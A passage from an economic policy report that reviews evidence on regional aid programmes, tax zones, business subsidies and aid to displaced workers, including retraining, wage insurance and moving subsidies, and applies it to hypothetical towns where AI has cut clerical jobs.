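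In 1986, income per square kilometre was 30% to 50% higher on the aided side. In 2010, 16 years after the aid ended, the gap had not shrunk. The aided side had more people, more jobs and more buildings and machinery, but its workers were no better educated.

Comparing neighbouring areas on either side of an aid boundary exaggerates the benefit if firms move across it. If a workshop with 100 employees moves two kilometres east to collect a grant, the aided side gains 100 jobs and the other side loses 100. The gap between them grows by 200, although the country has gained no jobs. Von Ehrlich and Seidel found that such moves explain a substantial part of the gap. They write in the published version, *The Persistent Effects of Place-Based Policy* (Ehrlich and Seidel, 2018), that this raises doubts about whether the programme had any net benefit.

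It also offers an explanation of why the gap lasted. More firms and residents brought local governments more tax revenue, which they used to keep public investment higher after the federal money stopped. If that is right, the strip still depended on public spending, but the aid had enabled local taxpayers to take over the funding.

Most of the benefit went to existing landowners. Land rents in the strip rose by about 30%, roughly enough to offset the rise in income per person, as the Rosen-Roback model predicts when people move freely.

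### Italy's long programme for the South

Italy spent much more than the United States or West Germany. Between 1950 and 1992, its state agency for the South, the Cassa per il Mezzogiorno, spent $450 billion in 2010 dollars, an average of about 1% of national output a year. In the first decade, most of the money went to farmland, water, roads and other basic infrastructure. After 1957, the focus moved to grants for companies that built factories.

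From 1960, the government concentrated part of this aid in 14 "Industrial Development Areas", each around a provincial capital. Each area had to include every municipality bordering the capital but could leave out those further away. Incoronato and Lattanzio (2026), in *Place-Based Industrial Policies and Local Development in the Long Run*, used this rule to compare bordering municipalities with others slightly further out. They checked the results against similar rings around cities in the Centre and North, which did not have the programme, because suburbs may grow faster than outlying villages even without aid.

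When the programme ended in the late 1970s, the industrial areas had about 40 more workers per square kilometre than they would otherwise have had. By 2011 the difference was about 60. Once the grants ended, factory employment no longer grew faster than elsewhere, and almost all of the later growth came from services, which the programme had hardly subsidised. In the early years, the areas gained roughly one service job for each factory job, mostly in shops, hotels and other local services. From the 1980s, a growing number of the service jobs were in finance, communications and business services.

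Incoronato and Lattanzio argue that the kind of factory mattered. The areas attracted an unusually large share of high-technology manufacturing, which buys about twice as much in skilled services as other manufacturing and trains people whom service firms later hire. In 2011, wages were still about 10% higher than they would have been without the investment, and the share of people in their early thirties with a degree was 9 percentage points higher.

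The same grants did much less in other parts of the South. Along the northern edge of the aided region, in places that were often remote and started with few firms, factory jobs increased for a while and then the gain faded. Skilled services, wages and education did not respond. The two groups of places differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that aid works best where a region already has a sizeable city and some industry. Millden would probably meet that condition better than a village 50 miles away, and a poor region without a city might not meet it at all.

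The industrial areas cost about $25,000 per job in 2011 prices, or about $37,600 when Incoronato and Lattanzio include the economic cost of raising the taxes. These figures are based on jobs in 2011. The job gain was smaller when the programme ended, and using it would raise the cost per job by about 50%, so an evaluation in 1980 would have been harsher. Incoronato and Lattanzio also estimate that workers, firms and landlords in the areas gained €86 billion between 1991 and 2011, close to the programme's total cost of €88 billion. That estimate excludes gains in other years and effects on the rest of Italy.

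Places just outside the industrial areas lost factory workers to them while the grants lasted. These losses accounted for 30% to 50% of the measured gain in factory jobs in the 1970s, but had disappeared by the 2000s. Workers could also have come from much further away, and a comparison of neighbouring villages would not show this.

### What the South gained and the North lost

Cerrato and Filippucci (2025), in *How Big Is the Big Push?*, studied the whole Italian programme and looked for those more distant losses. They found that southern provinces with industrial areas gained jobs almost entirely because fewer people left for the North and other parts of the South. The South still had a net loss of around 3 million people to the rest of Italy between 1951 and 1991, so the programme slowed the migration but did not stop it.

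They then built a model of two regions and used their local estimates to set its main values. In the model, the programme raised southern output in 2011 by €53 billion, or 19%. It lowered output in the rest of Italy by €27 billion, or 2.7%, because workers and private investment had stayed in the South or moved there. The national gain was therefore only about half of the South's, and raised Italy's total output by a little under 2%.

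Cerrato and Filippucci estimate that the programme's benefits exceeded its costs by 34%. They estimate that an equally large programme spending the same amount per person everywhere would have had benefits 68% above costs, even though they assumed that each euro raised productivity 1.5 times as much in the South as elsewhere. Workers in the Centre and North produced more, so keeping people in the South meant giving up some output.

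The programme also did little to close the gap that had justified it. It made the South's economy larger, but in the model it narrowed the wage gap between the South and the rest of Italy by only 2.3%, because workers could move until pay in the South was little higher than it would have been without the programme.

### European Union funds

Many poor European regions now depend on the European Union for aid instead of a national programme. The EU set aside more than €350 billion for regional policy between 2014 and 2020, about a third of its budget. In the most heavily aided regions, earlier payments came to about €230 per person a year, within the range of West Germany's spending on its border strip.

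A region usually qualifies for the most generous EU regional support if its output per person is below 75% of the EU average. Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich compared regions on either side of that line and found that the money raised growth in output per person but not in employment. They later estimated that 36% of recipient regions received more than the amount that would have maximized growth across the EU, and that 18% could have received less without growing more slowly. Returns fall as funding increases, presumably because regions fund their most useful projects first and small administrations can manage only so many at a time.

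In further work with data up to 2013, the same economists found that growth weakened again when a region lost its top-priority status. This can be consistent with the German result, which concerns income per square kilometre. That measure stays high if a region keeps the people and buildings that the aid attracted, even if each resident is no better off than before. The further work measured growth in output per person, which depends on whether residents keep becoming more productive.

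The 75% rule relies on estimates of regional output, which are sometimes wrong, so a region can receive more or less money than its true output would justify. Fritz and van der List (2025), in *Reshaping the Economy?*, use these errors as a natural experiment. They link EU-funded projects in Italy to company accounts to study the effect on productivity. This design avoids a weakness of simpler studies of EU aid, which compare genuinely poorer regions with richer ones.

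### Research spending in chosen places

Factories and dams are a poor model for AI laboratories, and Kline and Moretti warn against assuming that their results apply to high-technology clusters. Two Cold War government research programmes are a closer comparison.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied American spending on the space race, which rose in response to Soviet advances rather than the needs of particular towns. They found that research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, both locally and nationally. However, the gains were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending. A government that wants to help a region therefore can't assume that spending on research will do more than spending the same amount on something else, such as roads.

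The Soviet Union created "science cities", towns devoted to research, often in places chosen for secrecy or military reasons. Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia compared them with Russian towns that had been similar when the science cities were founded. State funding collapsed after 1991, but the science cities still had more highly skilled workers, larger research and computing sectors and more international patents.

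This is the best evidence that a government can create a lasting research centre outside an existing hub, but the Soviet state could direct scientists to a town and restrict their chances of leaving, which no democracy can do. A public lab can bring an AI researcher to Millden, but she can move to Larkport the following month, so the lab would have to match Larkport's salaries for as long as it wanted to keep her.

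### What the lasting gains had in common

| Programme | Public money | Compared with | Early effect | Decades later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | About $20 billion (2000 dollars) | Counties in regions where Congress rejected similar plans | Farm and factory jobs grew 10 to 12 points a decade faster | Farm gain gone, factory jobs still growing faster |
| US war plants | $7 billion (1940s dollars) | Counties of similar size without a large plant | About 30% more factory jobs | Population about 20% larger |
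| West German border strip | €1.3 billion to €2.5 billion a year (2010 prices) | Places just outside the strip | Income per square kilometre 30% to 50% higher | No sign of decline |
| Italy's industrial areas | About 0.5% of national output a year | Slightly more distant municipalities | 40 more workers per square kilometre | 60 more workers per square kilometre |

All four programmes were large relative to the places they aided. The best evidence that size matters comes from the American war plants. Large and small plants were built in the same years for the same reasons, but only the large ones had a measurable effect.

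How long the spending lasted seems to matter less than what remained afterwards. The US government built its war plants within a few years, and their effects lasted for decades because companies kept running them. In Germany, local governments kept investing. In the Tennessee Valley, local taxpayers and electricity customers paid to maintain the dams. Support for farming, by contrast, raised employment only while the federal money lasted. By this standard, a grant that pays a company for each year it stays in Millden is less likely to have lasting effects than a power line, a college or a building that another employer could use if the company left.

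Italy's industrial areas kept growing because their factories trained people who could move into better service jobs. America's war plants raised the pay of local men because the jobs required little training. An AI programme that creates jobs only for people with doctorates would offer displaced claims clerks neither benefit, although it could still increase the town's population and rents.

Four programmes in three countries are too few to separate these explanations. Scale, infrastructure and good timing mostly came together, and all four programmes began between 1933 and 1971, when manufacturing was still a major source of new jobs. Researchers may also be more likely to study programmes whose results are still visible. However, Incoronato and Lattanzio review some studies of programmes whose areas boomed but then failed to move beyond the subsidised industries, and von Ehrlich and Seidel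 cite work that found no lasting effect from urban renewal in Berlin.

The national effects are less certain than the local ones because nobody can observe Italy without the programme. Kline and Moretti rely on models in which people move easily between regions, as do Cerrato and Filippucci, but the studies of Chinese imports found that few displaced workers moved. Cerrato and Filippucci tested what would happen if nobody could move. Benefits then exceeded costs by 24% instead of 34%, but the programme narrowed the gap in output per worker between the Centre and North and the South by 8.4%. If displaced clerks stay in Millden, as factory workers mostly stayed in their towns, aid to Millden would probably take fewer workers from Larkport and do more to narrow the pay gap.

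## Evaluations of tax zones and business subsidies

Most public help for employers is much smaller than the programmes in the Tennessee Valley or southern Italy, and in the United States it usually takes one of two forms. A tax zone is an area, often only a few neighbourhoods, where any business or investor that meets written conditions can claim a tax break. A firm-specific deal is a package that officials negotiate with one company while it chooses a site. According to the Richmond Fed's *Are Place-Based Policies a Boon for Everyone?*, some deals reward hiring and others offset the cost of buildings and equipment, but officials offer all of them to attract investment that would not otherwise come.

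Tax zones and business subsidies can both waste money by paying for jobs that would have come anyway or by moving jobs from nearby. In a tax zone, no official asks whether a business would have invested without the tax break, and the boundary may run down the middle of a street, so a business could qualify by moving to the other side. Officials negotiating a subsidy can ask whether the company would have invested anyway, but only the company knows the answer, and it has an incentive to say it needs the money.

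### Empowerment Zones and state enterprise zones

In 1994 the federal government set up Empowerment Zones in poor parts of Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York and Philadelphia-Camden. The average zone had about 113,000 residents and a poverty rate of 48%. Employers could claim a tax credit of 20% of the first $15,000 they paid each year to anyone who both lived and worked in the zone. The credit was worth up to $3,000 a worker, when the average zone worker earned about $16,000. Each zone could also draw on $100 million in grants for training, business advice, infrastructure and social services.

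*Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy* (Busso, Gregory and Kline, 2013) compares these neighbourhoods with others that local governments nominated but the federal government rejected or accepted only in later rounds. Over the 1990s, employment rose by 12% to 21% relative to the comparison areas, and the weekly pay of residents who worked in their own zone rose by 8% to 13%. Few families wanted to move to a very poor neighbourhood for a $3,000 subsidy, so population and rents hardly changed, and workers kept most of the gain.

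*Results of the federal urban Empowerment Zone program*, a shorter account by the same economists, values the rise in workers' pay at $296 million a year. Only $109 million of this went to residents who worked in their zone, the group whose wages clearly rose. The rest comes from small, statistically insignificant increases among commuters and residents who worked elsewhere. On the least favourable reading of the data, pay rose by only about $37 million a year and rents by $67 million.

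The government had spent about $600 million on credits and grants by 2000, when the zones had roughly 404,000 jobs. If that was 12% more than they would otherwise have had, the programme added about 43,000 jobs at $14,000 each. That is a low cost per job, but it leaves out private and local money, which the zones put at $7 for every grant dollar, a figure that auditors doubted. It also leaves out losses elsewhere. Most of the comparison neighbourhoods were in other cities, so if a workshop moved into Detroit's zone from a few streets away, its jobs would count as a gain and the loss on its old street would not appear. Earlier research cited in *Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones* (Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark, 2025) found that Empowerment Zones drew business from nearby areas.

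Many states run their own enterprise zones, usually with tax breaks but without such large grants. Neumark and Simpson, in *Place-Based Policies*, call the evidence on enterprise zones "very mixed". In 2010, David Neumark and Jed Kolko mapped California's zones street by street and found no effect on employment. A year later, John Ham and colleagues found gains from state and federal zones. Differences between the zones probably explain part of the disagreement. A Cato Institute brief describes research in which California's zones did better where administrators marketed the incentives.

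### Opportunity Zones

Opportunity Zones, which Congress created in 2017, give tax breaks to investors instead of employers. Someone who sells shares at a profit can put that profit into a fund that invests in a zone, pay the tax on it later, and, if they hold the new investment for ten years, pay no tax on its growth. An investor who puts $1 million into a block of flats and would normally pay 20% tax on any gain saves $200,000 if the building doubles in value, but nothing on the building if its value stays the same. The tax break is therefore largest for the most profitable projects, which developers were most likely to build anyway.

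*Opportunity Zones* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that Opportunity Zone funds held more than $108 billion in assets at the end of 2024, mostly in property development. The tax cost was about $8.2 billion over 2020–24.

Governors chose the 8,764 original zones from about 42,000 eligible census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, and tended to pick tracts that were already improving. Freedman and colleagues therefore compared the zones with unchosen tracts, giving more weight to those that had followed a similar path before 2018. They found that the zones had 1.3% more jobs than they would otherwise have had. But poor tracts next to a zone lost 0.8% of their jobs, which offset about 83% of the zones' gains. When they included better-off neighbouring tracts, the losses exceeded the gains.

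That last result would mean the tax break destroyed jobs overall. This is possible if it pulled investment to less productive sites, but it is a lot to infer from small percentage changes. Alina Arefeva and colleagues used different data up to 2021 and found larger gains inside the zones and some gains in neighboring tracts.

Residents benefited little on either account. Freedman and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in eight of the new jobs went to people who lived in any Opportunity Zone, and more than three-quarters went to people from better-off tracts. Residents' median earnings did not clearly rise, and poverty did not fall. The number of employed residents grew by 0.8%, but their new jobs were outside the zones. The share of residents with a degree rose, and more people had recently moved in, so newcomers probably account for much of the increase in employment.

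The evidence is better for housing. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington organisation that has long promoted the zones, estimates that they raised home building by 70% and added more than 416,000 homes between 2019 and early 2025, 97% of which developers would not otherwise have built. Homes may be harder to displace than jobs, because a new café takes customers from an old one, whereas a city short of housing can fill both old and new flats. Even so, one fund told GAO that it had trouble letting its flats because other zone projects had built too many in the area. *The Impact of Opportunity Zones on Private Investment and Economic Activity* (Corinth and Feldman, 2023) found only small and statistically insignificant effects on investment in shops, offices and industrial buildings.

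### The second round of zones

A 2025 law made the tax break permanent, with new zones every ten years, and changed several of the rules.

| | First round | Second round, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of zones | 8,764 | 6,576 |
| Income test for a tract | Median family income up to 80% of the state or metropolitan figure | Up to 70% |
| Or a poverty rate of at least 20% | At any income | Only if median family income is at most 125% of the state or metropolitan figure |
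| Better-off tracts next to a zone | Could qualify | Cannot qualify |
| Cut in the taxable profit that an investor puts in | 10% after five years, 15% after seven | 10% after five years, or 30% through a rural fund |
| Reporting | Little beyond what tax collection needs | Yearly returns that include full-time jobs and housing |

GAO estimates that 31% of the old zones would fail the new tests. The new tests should direct more of the money to poorer places, although investors can still avoid the poorest zones.

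Newsroom America's *Treasury, IRS Designate Over 6,500 Opportunity Zones Effective January 2027* (2026) reports that the Treasury accepted every tract that governors nominated. Of these, 2,594 (39%) are rural, compared with a third of eligible tracts. Governors were presumably responding to the larger rural tax break. Yet Freedman and colleagues found no gains in jobs, earnings or poverty in the first round's rural zones. A bigger tax break could help if those zones failed because investors stayed away, but not if investors came and created few jobs. There is too little data on individual projects from the first round to tell which happened. Six of the 16 funds that GAO interviewed were interested in rural projects. One pointed out that building costs are similar in rural areas and cities, but rural rents are lower.

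State officials have become less sure what the programme achieves. In 2020, officials in 20 states and territories told GAO that its overall effect was positive, and officials in another 20 were unsure. By 2025, the counts were 11 and 29. Better evidence will take time, since the Treasury does not have to report on jobs and poverty in the new zones until the sixth year.

### Winning a large plant

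Supporters of firm-specific deals argue that a big employer makes the firms around it more productive, so a subsidy can pay for itself even if it looks expensive per job. The best-known evidence comes from a 2010 study of 47 large factory openings by Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti. The trade magazine *Site Selection* reported which county each company had chosen and which had come second. BMW, for example, picked the Greenville-Spartanburg area of South Carolina over Omaha, Nebraska. Like the places with cancelled data centres, the runner-up counties make a good comparison because the company had judged them suitable too.

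In the seven years before a new plant opened, existing factories in winning and losing counties had similar trends in productivity. Five years after the opening, those in the winning counties produced about 12% more from the same inputs than those in the losing counties. The gain was larger in factories whose workers and technology were similar to the new plant's, as the theory of agglomeration predicts. Wages also rose, so the factories' profits rose by less than their productivity.

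In 2020, Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar studied a sample of later deals, from 2002 to 2017, that included technology and service companies as well as manufacturers. The average deal was worth about $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or $107,000 per job. Employment grew in the subsidized company's industry, but they found no strong evidence that the deals raised growth in the wider local economy. Poorer places paid more per job.

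The two studies measure different things, since existing factories can become more productive without hiring anyone. The kind of employer probably matters too. A car plant in the 1980s bought parts from nearby firms and trained workers those firms could later hire, while a warehouse or back office may do little of either. The later sample is the better guide to what a typical deal achieves today, and the earlier one shows what is possible when a new plant has similar neighbours. By that reasoning, an AI laboratory would do more for Larkport, which already has software firms, than for Millden. Neither study shows a gain for the country as a whole, because Omaha might have gained as much from BMW as South Carolina did.

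### The cost of a job

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. The other companies, at least three-quarters of recipients, would have done much the same without the money.

Suppose the town of Millden gives employers with a total of 400 jobs tax breaks worth $25,000 a job, or $10 million in all. If the tax breaks caused 25% of those jobs, Bartik's upper figure, the town paid $100,000 for each of 100 new jobs. If they caused 2%, his lower figure, it paid $1.25 million for each of eight.

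Bartik estimates that some business services cost much less per job created than tax incentives do. These services include customised training, in which a college designs a course for a particular employer, and advice to small manufacturers. He reasons that a dollar of good advice can be worth several dollars to a small firm that doesn't know where to find it, while a dollar of tax relief is worth only a dollar. In the example, $10 million of training and advice would outperform even the best case for the tax breaks if it created more than 100 jobs. However, fewer studies have examined these services, and a government can't expand them as quickly as it can sign a tax deal, because it needs experienced advisers and teachers.

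### Rewarding local hiring or investment

Empowerment Zones paid employers to hire residents, while Opportunity Zones pay investors regardless of who gets the jobs. Most people who work in a neighbourhood live somewhere else. In 2000, residents held fewer than one in ten jobs in the Empowerment Zones (about 38,000 of 404,000). A subsidy for buildings in such a place will mostly create jobs for commuters.

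The evidence that the wage credit favored residents is clearer for pay than for jobs. Pay rose by up to 13% for residents who worked in their zone and by 0.5% for commuters. Busso and colleagues' estimates of who got the jobs are imprecise, but they imply that only about 5,000 of some 39,000 extra jobs went to residents, a share only slightly higher than in Opportunity Zones.

A hiring credit is not enough in itself to create jobs. California's enterprise zones offered one, and Neumark and Kolko found no increase in jobs. The Empowerment Zones combined a hiring credit with large grants, and they covered very poor neighbourhoods that few outsiders wanted to move to. There were only six of these zones, too few to show how much each feature contributed. Busso and colleagues warn that the same subsidy could work less well in a less distressed area, where more people would move in to collect it.

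Conditions on payment seem to matter more consistently. Coughter, summarising a review by Freedman and Neumark, reports that programmes create more jobs when officials choose among applicants and pay only for results than when anyone who qualifies can claim. The California Competes Tax Credit works this way, and companies that miss their hiring targets can lose the credit. *Combining Rules and Discretion in Economic Development Policy* (Freedman, Neumark and Khanna, 2021) found that it had a large local multiplier. Later research found no sign that the jobs had moved from other states, though they could have come from elsewhere in California.

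Choosing applicants well requires skilled officials who can resist political pressure. It can also steer money away from the places that need it most, because the companies most likely to expand in response to a subsidy are often in stronger towns. An agency that wanted the most jobs per dollar might reasonably turn Millden down, even though a new job would help a displaced clerk more there than in a stronger town.

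## Evaluations of aid to displaced workers

If the government helped a displaced clerk in Millden directly, she would not have to wait for a subsidised employer to arrive. The United States did this for 60 years through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme lapsed in 2022, but members of Congress and AI companies have pointed to it as a model for helping workers displaced by AI.

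### Retraining after a factory closes

Workers qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) only if the Department of Labor approved a petition from three or more of them, or from their employer, union or state careers centre. An investigator in Washington decided whether the plant had cut jobs because of imports, because its owner had moved production abroad, or because it traded with a plant affected in either way. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off over about three years. Covered workers who enrolled in a course could have the fees paid and draw unemployment benefits for up to three years, instead of the usual 26 weeks.

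Comparing people who retrained with people who didn't would be misleading, since those who enrol may be more determined or have fewer job offers. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others, and that which investigator a plant got was close to chance. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one approves 50% of very similar ones. If workers in the lenient investigator's cases earn $15,000 more on average over ten years, the extra approvals must explain it:

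effect of approval = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in approval rates = $15,000 ÷ 0.3 = $50,000

Using data on about 300,000 displaced workers, Hyman estimated that retraining raised their earnings by around $50,000 over ten years. Trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they studied, then overtook the comparison group. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. By the tenth year, however, the two groups were earning the same. The gain faded only in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects that those courses taught skills that soon went out of date. A short course in using a particular AI product could have the same problem.

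The aid cost about $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits, or $50,000 over two years, so the gain was about as large as the spending. Hyman estimates an annual return of 0% to 9.1%. He treats this as a lower bound, partly because only 25% to 45% of workers offered TAA take it up, which dilutes the measured effect.

An official 2012 evaluation was much more negative, with a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. It compared trainees with similar unemployed people and followed them for only four years, and many trainees finished their courses during the Great Recession. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding people who are alike in every way that matters. However, his sample mostly represents stand-alone rural factories, which are a different kind of workplace from a claims office.

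### Why so few workers got help

TAA's bigger failure was its reach. Jacob Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), published by the think tank Equitable Growth, reports that officials approved none of the first 26 petitions, over more than six years. Approvals rose to 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% the next year under the Reagan administration. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Chinese imports may have eliminated up to 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Spread over seven years, those losses would average about 290,000 a year, so training would have reached fewer than one in five of these displaced workers even if every trainee had lost a job to Chinese imports.

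Leibenluft's main lesson for AI is that officials should worry less about helping the wrong people. They could treat anyone laid off from a listed high-risk occupation as eligible, without requiring proof that AI caused the layoff, and set a deadline for approving aid. He would also devote most of the aid to improving support for all displaced workers, with extra aid for those displaced by AI.

He is probably right that it is hard to prove AI caused a layoff. An investigator could check whether a plant's customers had switched to imports, but an insurer that cuts 300 clerks may be using AI, losing business and reversing overhiring at the same time. It would also be odd to give a well-paid programmer displaced by AI more help than a cleaner who lost her job for another reason. The drawback of universal support is its cost, because it also pays many people who would soon have found work anyway.

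### What ordinary benefits replaced

Most people who lost work to Chinese imports relied on benefits other than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). In a 2013 study of US commuting zones, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 a year per resident, while earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Since about two-thirds of residents are of working age, the payments replaced about a sixth of the lost earnings. Medical, retirement and disability benefits made up most of the $58, and TAA accounted for about 23 cents.

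Disability and retirement benefits tend to end careers, because few people who start claiming them go back to work. Unemployment benefits stop when a worker finds a job. But according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 article from the Chicago Fed, most of displaced workers' lost earnings come after that point, because the new job pays less.

How long displaced workers need benefits varies widely by country. The OECD's *Back to work*, a comparison of nine countries that predates generative AI, found that nearly 90% of displaced workers in Finland and Sweden had a new job within a year, compared with about 30% in France and Portugal.

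### Wage insurance

Wage insurance covers part of the loss that unemployment benefits leave out. From 2009, TAA workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of training. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000.

Suppose a 52-year-old clerk who earned $50,000 takes a job at $40,000. She gets half the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, and reaches the $10,000 limit after two years. If the new job paid $30,000, she would get $10,000 in the first year and nothing in the second. The two-year period began when a worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so a long search could reduce the total payment.

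*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. This is a regression discontinuity design, like the study of West Germany's border strip, but the cutoff is an age instead of a border. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The paper therefore measures the same jump at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, and subtracts it. Those workers faced the change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

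The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. In the first two years, those eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed than slightly younger workers who just missed out. The younger workers had caught up after four years. Over those four years, the younger workers earned about $69,000, and eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments.

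Most of the gain came from eligible workers going back to work about three months sooner. Their starting pay was no lower, even though wage insurance might have encouraged them to settle for worse jobs. Hyman and his co-authors think this is because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so a quick return made up for being less choosy. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or move to another county, and the results were similar in places with high and low unemployment.

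| Government's cost or saving | Per eligible worker |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| Lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts | $10,818 |
| **Net saving** | **about $7,700** |

The average payment is low because many eligible workers did not know about the programme. Slightly over half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which TAA had made unusually long. But the extra tax alone would have covered the cost, so the result does not depend on the long benefits.

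A larger programme might do less well. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to adjust their wages. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the same economists warn that employers might offer lower pay if they knew many applicants had a subsidy. A clerk who finds work three months sooner may also take a vacancy that another displaced clerk would have filled, which matters more in a town where AI has cut many similar jobs at once.

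Wage insurance also depends on jobs being available. A Canadian trial offered a random sample of displaced workers three-quarters of their lost wages if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The effects were modest, mainly because many could not find a suitable job in time.

The American rules would exclude many of the workers AI seems to affect first. A Larkport programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $100,000 would get nothing because of the $50,000 limit. A graduate who never got a first job would not qualify either, because they have no previous wage to insure.

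Wage insurance may be better value than training for workers who qualify. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used Virginia's records and found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

### Help with moving

TAA refunded 90% of the cost of looking for work and moving, yet these refunds made up less than 0.1% of its spending, so cost was evidently not the main obstacle to moving. In counties with above-average unemployment, however, Hyman found that approval for TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone, which he attributes mostly to the training. People seem more willing to move when they have a new skill to offer employers elsewhere.

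Germany's employment agencies subsidise unemployed people who take a distant job. Some local agencies favour these subsidies more than others, and in 2017 Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt used this difference to estimate the subsidies' effects, much as Hyman used differences in investigators' leniency. They found that people who moved with a subsidy earned more and kept their jobs longer than they would have otherwise, largely because they had searched over a wider area.

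Subsidies for moving work only if employers elsewhere are hiring. They would do little for Millden's clerks if insurers in Larkport were cutting the same jobs.

### Training designed with employers

General retraining has a mixed record, but sector training has done better. In these programmes, a provider picks an industry with vacancies nearby, designs a course with its employers, and helps trainees with job applications and practical problems such as childcare. Economists have tested several in randomised trials, in which a lottery decides which suitable applicants get a place. In the trials that the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed, earnings rose by more than a tenth. The gains lasted and came mostly from moving people into better-paid industries.

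These results may not carry over to displaced workers. The trials mainly recruited low-wage workers, and providers screened out applicants who seemed unlikely to finish. A clerk who loses her job after 25 years was earning more than those workers, so the same course may not restore her old wage. One of the most successful programmes, Per Scholas in New York, trained people for computer support, and AI can now do part of that work.

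Sector training also needs local employers. The OECD warns that even the best-trained workers won't find jobs where no firms are hiring, and that too many trade adjustment programmes only retrain people. If Millden's insurer closes its office, the town may have no employer to help design a course.

### Aid to people and aid to places

| Test | Aid to displaced workers | Aid to places |
|---|---|---|
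| Reaches people who lost jobs | Directly, but TAA reached a minority of them | Rarely. Fewer than one in eight new jobs in Opportunity Zones went to residents of any zone |
| Helps others who stay | Mostly through what recipients spend locally | Often brings jobs, but can raise rents |
| Helps the next generation | No direct effect on people who never had the lost job | Men born near US war plants earned about 2.5% more |
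| Cost | Wage insurance saved money. TAA cost about $50,000 per trainee | About $25,000 per job in Italy's industrial areas, $107,000 in typical US company deals |

Aid to people is a better way to help the clerks than bringing a new employer to Millden, because that employer would probably hire mostly other people, as happened in the areas hit by Chinese imports.

The case for aid to places is stronger for residents other than the displaced workers. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies?*, an OECD paper on small European regions, found that mass layoffs between 2008 and 2018 persistently lowered regional employment, on average more in rural regions. If 600 clerks lose their jobs, wage insurance reduces the harm to local cafés by giving the clerks more to spend, but it ends after two years. Training that leads the clerks to move away could hurt the cafés further.

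The largest gap in aid to displaced workers is that it leaves out young people who were never hired. No such programme would cover a school-leaver who never got a job in a claims office, and AI may affect young people mainly by keeping them from being hired, as Chinese imports did.

The costs are harder to compare because one column gives the cost of helping a person and the other the cost of adding a job, which may not go to a displaced worker. What Works Growth's *Responding to major job losses*, a British review of mostly European programmes, found little information on whether support after large layoffs is worth its cost. When the reviewers compared two schemes for whole areas, the smaller looked like better value for the displaced workers, but the larger may have brought wider benefits.

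### Combining the two after a closure

The OECD recommends combining place-based policies with help for individual workers, since each can reach people the other misses. Its report *Place‑based policies for displaced workers* draws on eight international case studies of past economic shocks. It focuses mainly on the closure of a large employer, which can spread job losses through suppliers and strain local services. Helping the dismissed workers find jobs elsewhere would not solve either problem.

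A closure in Denmark shows how the two kinds of aid can be combined. In 2009, the shipping company A.P. Møller–Mærsk decided to close its shipyard near Odense, which faced competition from cheaper Asian labour. According to a European Commission case study, the company, the city and the workers' union planned the retraining together, and the site became an industrial park. Each worker got an individual plan, and because many wanted to stay in the area, the organisers looked for nearby jobs first. The Commission calls the project a showcase, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many workers would have found jobs without the aid. Denmark's strong unions also helped, whereas few American clerks belong to a union.

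Wage insurance could combine the two approaches more simply. Hyman, Kovak and Leive suggest offering it in particular places, because it got people back to work without leading them to move. A government could open it to anyone who loses a job in a town with long-term joblessness. Millden's clerks would then qualify without proving that AI had replaced them, and their pay would stay in the town. But the town would still need employers with vacancies.

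### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Congress has so far concentrated on measuring the problem. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that deal directly with AI's effects on work, mainly by seeking better data and more training. One of them, from Democratic senator Mark Warner and Republican senator Mike Rounds, would create a commission to report on training, unemployment insurance and tax, according to MeriTalk. At a July 2026 hearing on a data bill from Republican senator Jim Banks, one expert asked for standard definitions so that figures on AI's effects would be comparable (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

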